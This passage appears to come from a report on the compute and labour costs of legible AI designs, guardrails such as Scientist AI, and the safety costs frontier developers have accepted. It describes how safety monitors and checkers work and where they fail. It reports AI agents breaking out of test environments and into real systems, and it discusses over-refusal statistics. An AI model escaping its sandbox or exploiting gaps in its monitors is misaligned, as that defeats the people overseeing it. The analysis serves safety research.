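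Every legible model in the study should reach the same legibility score, such as locating the diamond in 95% of the thefts. Otherwise the larger models might become less legible, and the cost would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

The researcher then trains matched pairs of models, one opaque and one legible, on the same data at four or more levels of compute. The results give the cost factor $k$ at each level. Guide Labs trained four to six model sizes at each of four levels to find the best size for each level. For its diffusion models with concepts, this took roughly 3% as much compute as training Steerling-8B, so such a study is feasible for a developer who is considering a large legible model.

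The last step is to fit the cost factor against scale. A simple formula is

$$k(C) = k_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $C$ is the benchmark's compute, $k_0$ is the cost factor at a starting level $C_0$, and $\gamma$ describes how quickly the factor grows.

### Why the trend matters more than the level

If $\gamma$ is zero, a cost factor of 3 stays at 3 however large the models become. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the factor doubles with every thousandfold rise in compute, because $1000^{0.1}$ is about 2. The table compares a design with a constant factor of 3 to one whose factor starts at 1.5 but grows.

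| Increase in the benchmark's compute | Constant cost factor | Cost factor growing with $C^{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 |
| Thousandfold | 3 | 3 |
| Millionfold | 3 | 6 |
| Billionfold | 3 | 12 |

In small experiments the growing design looks twice as good, but it is twice as expensive after a millionfold increase.

The trend is also harder to measure. Guide Labs reports a loss exponent of 0.060 ± 0.002 (90% interval) for its ordinary autoregressive models. Suppose that a legible and an opaque design both have a true exponent of 0.060, but a researcher measures 0.058 for the legible one and 0.062 for the opaque one. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the ratio of legible to opaque compute needed for the same loss would appear to grow 2.6-fold, even though the true ratio had not changed.

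The choice of curve can matter even more. Guide Labs extrapolated the loss of its small concept models to Steerling-8B with two curves. A simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 and a curve with a minimum possible loss predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. Even the better forecast was too low by 0.11, which corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute at the rate the small models improved. Some of this error would cancel out in a comparison of the two designs if the same curve were wrong about both in the same way.

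A researcher should therefore leave the largest pair out of the fit and use the smaller pairs to predict its cost factor. If the prediction fails, the error range for a much larger model should be wider than the statistical interval.

### Costs that do not appear in the loss

Labelling is the easiest of these costs to estimate. For Steerling-8B, it took roughly 2% as much compute as training. To build the concept library, a model with 24 billion parameters first had to read and tag 44 million passages, which would have added roughly another 0.5%, not counting the instructions in each prompt. Labelling could cost much more for a world model if people had to establish what happened in each scene.

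People's time could be a larger expense. In OpenAI's sparse-network study, Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each small circuit. At that pace, one person would need about 150 years to read all 33,732 concepts in Guide Labs' library. Language models could do much of the reading, but people would still have to check some of it. Ammann similarly argues that as AI does more of the work of proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully.

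Labels also have to stay accurate as a model changes. Late in Steerling-8B's training, its labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information, a problem that had not appeared in Guide Labs' tests on smaller models. Developers therefore need to repeat their checks during training and for every new model. If 300 randomly chosen labels all pass a reliable check, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 checks without a failure.

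All of this work can also cause delay. Developers can label data before training starts, but they cannot finish reading a model until it exists. Hiring more readers shortens the delay only if they can work on different parts independently.

### How the estimate could go wrong

A poorly tuned opaque baseline makes the extra compute needed for legibility look smaller than it is. If poor tuning causes the opaque model to waste half its compute, a legible model that really needs 3 times as much compute as a well-tuned opaque one will appear to need only 1.5 times as much. Poor tuning of the legible model makes the factor look too large. Gao and colleagues found that sparser networks need higher learning rates, meaning larger changes at each training step. Identical settings can therefore put one model in a pair at a disadvantage, so the researcher should spend equal effort on tuning each.

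A model can also get a good legibility score without being legible. Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction comes from concepts rather than from the leftover part of the calculation. Removing the leftover part would raise this score to 100% by definition, even if nobody could understand the concepts. Gao and colleagues warn that the size of a circuit is only a proxy for how well people can understand it. Developers who repeatedly compare designs by their scores on staged thefts may choose one that suits those particular thefts, so they should save some for a final test.

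Small tasks can make a model seem easier to read than it is, because people already know what to look for. In Gao and colleagues' sparse network, the circuit that closes a quotation uses nine of the 41 connections between its parts and the rest of the network. The researchers are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They think the circuit for nested lists, whose main parts have 283 connections, would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. A better test would have one team build a simulated world with unfamiliar rules and another team work out those rules from the model.

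Researchers may also count one-off costs as permanent. Guide Labs hid too much of the text late in Steerling-8B's main training run because it used a schedule that had worked slightly better than the alternative in small tests. The model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the company corrected the schedule in a further stage of training. Another developer could avoid this mistake. But some work that looks like one-off research will recur, because a concept library needs new entries as the world changes and each new model needs new checks.

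### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer wants a legible predictor as good as an opaque one that takes $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. The developer has trained matched pairs only up to $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate must extrapolate over a 100,000-fold increase. All inputs in this example, including those in the table, are illustrative assumptions.

| Illustrative assumption | Low | Middle | High |
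|---|---|---|---|
| Cost factor at $10^{21}$ operations | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Growth exponent $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Labelling, as a share of the benchmark's training cost | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Parts that people must read | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Labels checked in each round | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One-off research | $20 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Models that share the research | 10 | 5 | 2 |

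The developer also employs 100 readers at $1,000 a day each. Each reads one part a day, as in OpenAI's study, and starts when training ends. During training, other staff, also paid $1,000 a day, check the labels in ten rounds, at half an hour per label. A month has 20 working days.

In the middle case, the cost factor grows from 3 to $3 \times 100{,}000^{0.05}$, or about 5.3. The same calculation gives 2 in the low case and 15.8 in the high case.

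| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $200 million | $533 million | $1,581 million |
| Labelling | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Reading | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Checking labels | $0.2 million | $2 million | $19 million |
| Share of one-off research | $2 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Total | $205 million | $560 million | $1,820 million |
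| Delay while people read | 0.5 months | 5 months | 50 months |

Compute accounts for most of the cost in all three cases. In the middle case, doubling all the other costs would add $27 million, while raising $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.1 would add about $415 million.

Reading has a much larger effect on the delay. If people could read a part in an hour instead of a day, the delay in the middle case would fall from five months to less than three weeks. In the high case, the developer would be more than four years late even after buying all the extra compute. A developer who could not buy it would also have to wait for effective compute to grow. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the wait would add about 2.4, 5.9 or 9.7 months to the reading time in the three cases.

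The totals leave out the cost of running the finished model. Suppose that the developer would have spent $300 million running the opaque predictor, and that the legible one also needs 5.3 times as much compute to run. That would add about $1.3 billion to the middle case, more than all the costs in the table combined. The developer should therefore measure the cost factor for running the model separately.

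The high case combines several pessimistic assumptions, so it is less likely than any one of them. One more matched pair could narrow the range. If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 0.1, extrapolating from $10^{21}$ to $10^{26}$ operations leaves the final cost factor uncertain by a factor of 3.2. Starting from a pair at $10^{23}$ would reduce this to 2. At the same price per operation, that pair would cost less than $1 million even in the high case, if the developer could choose good settings from the smaller runs.

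## Can a legible design compete in a few high-stakes roles?

A developer could avoid much of the cost of running a legible model by using it only where mistakes would do the most harm, and leaving everything else to an opaque one. Suppose a role takes up a share $s$ of all the compute a developer uses, and the safe design needs $k$ times as much compute in that role. The rest of the work still takes $1 - s$ and the role now takes $sk$, so total spending is multiplied by

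$$1 + s(k - 1).$$

If $s$ is 1% and $k$ is 100, spending roughly doubles. The table gives the multiplier for other cases.

| Role's share of compute | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 10.90 | 100.90 |

If a developer is willing to spend 10% more on compute overall, a role that normally uses a fraction $s$ of the compute can use up to $1 + 0.1/s$ times as much. The limit is 11 times for a role with 1% of the compute and 101 times for a role with 0.1%. OpenAI's weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, so they would fit only in roles with at most about 0.1% of the compute at the low end of that range and about 0.01% at the high end.

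The formula underestimates the cost if the role needs its own model. In the middle case of the worked estimate, an opaque predictor costs $100 million to train and $300 million to run, and a legible one needs about 5.3 times as much compute for both. If the legible model did 1% of the work, the total would rise from $400 million to about $946 million, because the developer would have to train both models. Training the legible model would add $533 million, while running it would add only $13 million. A restricted role reduces the cost of training only if a smaller or narrower model can fill it.

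### A high tax on alignment research

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research, because it does not have to compete for customers. In his example, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of this research from 1% to 11% of a new system's budget. This assumes that every generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work.

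He also considers a case in which researchers need to find a solution only once because it works for all later systems. Success then depends on whether people can raise enough money before it is too late. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and people could raise $200 billion, they could afford a hundredfold tax. If they could raise only $2 billion, even a threefold tax would be too much.

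For repeated work, Leike adds the condition that the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than the tax on the current one, or the taxes will compound. Suppose alignment research takes 1% of the compute, and using the safer design for it multiplies that compute by 10 in the first generation, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The overhead would then grow from 9% to 99% to 999%. A legible design whose compute multiplier grows with scale could violate this condition even if its first version added little overhead.

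Delay is still a problem. Leike says that if alignment research falls behind the development of more capable systems, people would have to slow or pause that development, which would be very hard to coordinate. Extra compute helps only if the safe system can do the research at all.

### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Hubinger analyses two designs that give up many uses of AI in order to be safer. In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data and use transparency tools to check that it is not also optimising for a goal. People then study the model's internals and use what they learn to make their own decisions. A human-legible world model would suit this well, because people could read it without first extracting its knowledge.

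In 2020, Hubinger thought developers could probably train powerful predictors competitively, but he did not know how much work it would take to extract what the predictors had learned. Extraction is still the most laborious part if each circuit takes a researcher a day. The safety check may also be harder than it sounds, because a model that can identify the best action for somebody else may have to search for that action itself. For instance, to predict what a clever thief will do, the SmartVault's predictor may have to work out the thief's best plan.

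Microscope AI's performance competitiveness depends on how many decisions people need to make. If the main uses of advanced AI are large decisions, like those a chief executive makes, paying a person to make each one adds little to the cost. Hubinger suggests that customers might pay more for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people. Microscope AI would not help with fine motor control, or with small decisions that are too numerous to justify hiring somebody. For example, it could help the SmartVault's owner decide where to build the vault but could not operate the actuators.

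STEM AI may act, but it must not model people. Developers train it on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. A system with no model of people should be much less able to deceive them. Hubinger warns that this restriction is not quite sufficient, because the system could design another system that does model people.

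Hubinger expected STEM AI's training competitiveness to depend on how well machine learning handles technical problems compared with language. Technical results since then have been impressive but do not settle the question. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks. The agents ran on a general-purpose model, so their success does not show that a model confined to technical subjects could do the same.

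STEM AI could still be performance competitive for someone who wants new medicines or materials, and Hubinger thinks the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. But it cannot do alignment research, the role where Leike would tolerate the highest tax. Its inventions might also make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align. Hubinger suggests concentrating on technologies that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but is unsure whether this would work.

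### Readable models in medicine

Hospitals already face a version of this choice, and in some cases the readable model costs nothing in accuracy. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the patient's probability of death and each $x_i$ is a fact such as age or blood pressure. Each $f_i$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the last sum covers a limited number of pairs of facts, which a doctor can view as heat maps. Adding up the terms gives the prediction, so nothing is hidden.

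The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The readable model scored about 0.86, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored about 0.85. The readable model scored about 0.78 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the opaque ones scored 0.77 and 0.78.

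Reading the pneumonia model revealed that, in its data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because hospitals gave them intensive treatment straight away. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to send home could have sent home the patients who most needed care. An opaque model could learn the same pattern and score just as well on past cases. With the readable model, doctors could find the curve for asthma and correct it.

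This is good evidence that a design can be legible in a high-stakes role with little loss of performance, and that legibility can prevent a mistake that accuracy tests miss. However, the records already consisted of facts that doctors understand, whereas the SmartVault has to find such facts in camera footage. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a closer case, a network that works from images. It graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting features that radiologists use, such as the narrowing of the joint, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network. But training it required labels for those features, and the researchers started with a short list of relevant features, which nobody has for a world model that must anticipate unfamiliar thefts.

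A model can be too large to read even when its format is readable. The readmission model used nearly 4,000 facts about each patient, with a curve for each fact. A doctor who spent one minute on each curve would need more than eight working days to see them all.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

A safe design could also check the work of a more capable but less trustworthy system. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, is meant to do this by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how it would work.

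The design's central component is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, developers record measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts, but they record most other text only as claims that somebody made. If someone writes on a website that a drug works, the training data records only that they wrote it. The Predictor then models possible reasons for the claim, one of which is that the drug works.

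Training rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after somebody uses an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. They hope it removes any incentive to steer events, since a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could otherwise learn to make its forecasts come true.

Separate code uses the Predictor to decide whether to release an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that revealing this number would lead to harm. The system therefore gives no prediction. More precisely, it calculates

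$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability, $H$ is a harm that the designers have specified, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7 for the toxin.

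The same method can check the proposed actions of another AI. Because people cannot specify every unacceptable outcome precisely, the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggests blocking an action if it is too likely to violate *any* plausible interpretation of the safety rules. This cautious rule would probably also block some useful actions, making the design less competitive on performance.

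Scientist AI is only partly legible. People can question the Predictor in ordinary language, and a component called the Explainer can list the statements that support an answer, but the network that produces the probabilities may still be opaque. The SmartVault's owner could ask how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, but the answer would help only if it depended on whether the diamond is there rather than on what people would believe. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partially solved the problem of ensuring this.

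Their main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any level of training loss before training begins. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at a given loss. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one in 100 Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

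Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, since one false belief about psychology could cause thousands of them. The theorem does not assume independence, but researchers cannot directly calculate $C$ or $R$. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that a proposed value of $R$ is too small, but finding none would not prove that value correct.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion covers whether honesty makes predictions worse, but not how much compute an honest predictor needs. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument applies in the limit of unlimited data and compute, and they don't estimate how much more compute a real system would need. Sorting the training data would add work to training. Each guardrail check also needs two estimates of harm, and more computation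 if the system averages over several explanations.

LawZero does not seem to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to monitor models such as Claude and Gemini.

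### The gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, the British programme behind the estimates of 3% to 20% of unconstrained AI's value, planned gatekeepers that were supposed to rely on mathematical proof. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

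To check a controller for the grid, people would need a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. The specification might limit how much the controller can raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI would then look for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that some certificates are much easier to check than to find. An opaque AI could therefore search for the certificate, and a small program that people trust could check it.

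The programme has not published a demonstration of a complete gatekeeper, and it has dropped much of the original plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, gives two reasons why it stopped funding specialised machine learning. He expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and he thought he would probably not have selected any of the teams that applied. The first reason is encouraging for training competitiveness, because developers may not need to train a special model to write the proofs.

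The programme also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids. It now focuses on cybersecurity, where ARIA's programme page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This work is useful preparation for building a gatekeeper, but it does not show how well a system with a gatekeeper would perform.

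### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, used to take too much work for all but a few critical programs. The proof for seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

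AI may make verified software faster and cheaper to produce, as Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025, and there are signs of this in mathematics. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost about $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million.

We cannot use the seL4 proof and Fermat's Last Theorem to calculate how fast the cost of verifying software is falling, because the seL4 proof showed that a program meets its specification and Fermat's Last Theorem is pure mathematics. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

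The example suggests that a safety method that once looked hopelessly uncompetitive may become practical when AI can do the work. Reading a world model might become practical too if AI can label its parts and people can check the labels with little effort. However, a computer can check a proof mechanically, and no equally reliable program can check whether a label such as "the diamond is in the vault" is true. Developers could prove that the SmartVault's software never unlocks both doors at once, but a thief could still get in some other way.

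### A checker that knows less

A checker may miss the plans it most needs to catch. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. A Scientist AI as capable as that system would probably cost about as much to run, and it is unclear why anybody would still use the untrusted system.

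A legible design could compete by checking certificates, because a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. It could also check only a few decisions. If a checker costs ten times as much to run per decision as the untrusted system but examines only 1% of decisions, it adds 10% to the cost, whereas replacing the untrusted system with it would cost ten times as much. There may also be work that a predictor cannot do by itself, such as operating the vault.

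Neither reply helps if safety depends on a fact that the checker doesn't know and nobody can prove. A checker that doesn't understand transistors would approve a plan that corrupts the vault's memory. The vault's search may then pick that plan because its footage looks best, as with a partly readable world model. Bengio and colleagues want an uncertain checker to withhold approval, but a checker may not be uncertain about a danger it has never considered. Their safety argument excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute.

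Many small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05. If the effects add together, the odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers must check the whole sequence as well as each answer, for example by setting a fixed limit on the total risk.

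### Wider roles and missing checks

A design that is affordable in a small role may become unaffordable as that role grows. If its cost factor is 100 and its role grows from 1% to 10% of the compute, total spending rises from about twice to about 11 times the original amount. The role could grow just because AI agents take more actions that need checking, even if no one puts the design to new uses. Developers would then be tempted to check fewer actions or use a cheaper checker.

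The safety argument may not cover the wider role either. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero wants to build an add-on for existing models first, but might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero is already researching versions that can act, but Bengio and colleagues' argument covers only the Predictor. They leave the safety of larger agents built around it to future work.

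Rivals may also run powerful AI without a gatekeeper. Safeguarded AI originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme also hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. According to its page, recent progress has proved this wrong. A gatekeeper cannot stop someone with direct access to an equally capable system.

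Without a legal requirement, buyers are most likely to pay for a costly checker when they would suffer without it. A power grid operator has good reason to pay for one, because a blackout would hurt its business and a rival's unchecked controller would not make the operator's grid less safe. A company whose AI could help an attacker on another continent has less reason to pay, because most of the benefit would go to strangers.

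## What safety costs have frontier AI developers accepted so far?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have paid for some safety measures that mainly protect strangers. The amounts they paid are evidence of how much they might give up for a legible world model. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people value from what they give up rather than from what they say. If a company accepts a $10 million safety measure, it presumably values the result at $10 million or more. If it turns down a $50 million measure, either it values the result at less than that or it doubts that the measure would work.

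The estimate can be badly wrong if the company had other reasons to pay. Suppose the $10 million buys filters that stop a model from helping people make weapons. If the filters also bring in $6 million from cautious customers and save $3 million in fines, the company has shown only that it would pay $1 million for safety itself. A very cheap measure reveals little about the most a company would pay, since one that spends $10,000 might have had a limit of $11,000 or $10 million.

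Some safety measures help a company sell its products or shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. The law can also require safety measures, and OpenAI has a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company says its main policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond current law. Those practices are better evidence of what OpenAI would voluntarily give up for safety, while a delay that a government orders is no evidence of that.

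### Computation for filters and monitors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are extra models that monitor conversations with Claude and block attempts to extract dangerous information. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The researchers had already reduced this overhead by basing the classifiers on a smaller version of Claude. By Leike's measure, the performance tax is 23.7%, before counting any useful answers the classifiers block. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

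*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that uses a linear probe, a very simple calculation on Claude's internal activity, to monitor every exchange, and a larger classifier as a second stage. It had the lowest overhead and the best resistance to attack of the systems compared, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. As with InstructGPT, developers lowered the method's cost with practice. Businesses also prefer a model that strangers cannot easily misuse, so both versions probably recover part of their cost.

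OpenAI accepted a similar overhead in 2026. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company then expanded:

1. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
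3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this overhead.

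The overhead's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much the company monitors. It would be 10% if the monitored work used half of all compute. Coverage has grown since August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Monitoring also protects OpenAI's own systems, so the company would have had reason to pay for some of it out of self-interest alone.

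### The pledge of a fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. This seems to be the largest share of resources that a frontier developer has publicly promised to safety.

Less than a year later, the Superalignment team no longer existed. Fortune (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its compute never came close to the promised 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2%. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general. Work by other teams would then count towards it, but outsiders would need a breakdown of the company's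 compute to check whether OpenAI met the pledge.

OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023, so even if fully kept, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's total compute as that total grew. If the total grew fivefold each year, the pledged amount would be 4% of it after one year and 0.8% after two.

The refused requests put an upper limit on how much compute OpenAI would give at the time to research that offered little it could sell soon. By these accounts, OpenAI would not give the team anything near a fifth of the company's compute. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) later listed eight more departures, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was first author on the prover-verifier study.

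Frontier developers do not seem to publish what share of their staff, compute or spending goes to safety. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, since training on human feedback could count as either safety work or product development. There is even less evidence about companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a report card on AI companies described by Axios, xAI and Meta had not shown that they invest more than minimally in safety research.

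### Weeks of delay

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, less than two months after the incident (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

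Many smaller jobs stopped too. OpenAI examined each one before deciding whether it could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. The company wrote that the changes had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in money or lost working days.

An existing promise helped cause the delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra had. The company therefore accepted a burden it had agreed to before knowing when it would arise. But the promise does not bind OpenAI completely, because its leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees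 the framework.

Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By November, the company said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, but did not say for how long.

OpenAI also significantly shortened its safety reviews after releasing GPT-4, according to reports mentioned by The Decoder. Shorter reviews are not always worse, because automated tests can do some checks faster. Still, the change suggests that OpenAI treated testing time as something to reduce, at least before the events of 2026.

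OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could make delays more regular, since every run would have to wait for its documentation. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

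### Customers and capabilities given up

A developer can also restrict how people use a finished model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. It warned that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much useful work the restrictions prevented customers from doing.

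Anthropic also gave up some usefulness for safety. One of its product leaders called the June 2026 release of a safer version of Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, the company was updating its Mythos and Fable models in response to criticisms of the original releases, including that a model refused too much. Customer complaints can therefore lead a developer to restore some of the usefulness it gave up.

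Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is harder to explain as marketing. After the company refused on safety grounds to do what the department wanted, the department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic may have gained goodwill elsewhere, but it lost a large customer, and the label could put off others. Its refusal may also have protected few people, because a competitor stepped in so quickly. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

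Some restrictions apply only to a developer's own research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer, after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. On October 9, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Tests without the internet are less realistic, so the company gave up some knowledge of what its models would do in ordinary use. It also avoided the risk of another incident, which could have harmed it much more than losing that knowledge.

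Keeping a model internal is not always a sacrifice, because the developer can still use it. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its existing models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as calling it one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. Anthropic uses the model heavily for coding and generating data. The company gives up any revenue from selling access, but its researchers get a tool that rivals lack.

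### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says these evaluators could examine a company's internal systems, staff and documents, rather than only test a model from outside before release. GovAI recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

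In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on their access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

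Hosting a few visitors costs little money. The bigger drawback is that they may publish something embarrassing or learn secrets that would help a competitor. OpenAI says it is fulfilling a commitment under the White House accord, so political pressure may have contributed to its decision.

OpenAI has also given up some secrecy by publishing how well its models predict text during pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist admits that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

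The table lists the main cases, including the pledge that OpenAI reportedly did not keep. Most have no monetary figure, and the costs are in different units, so we cannot add them up.

| Date | Measure | Cost in its own unit | Another reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
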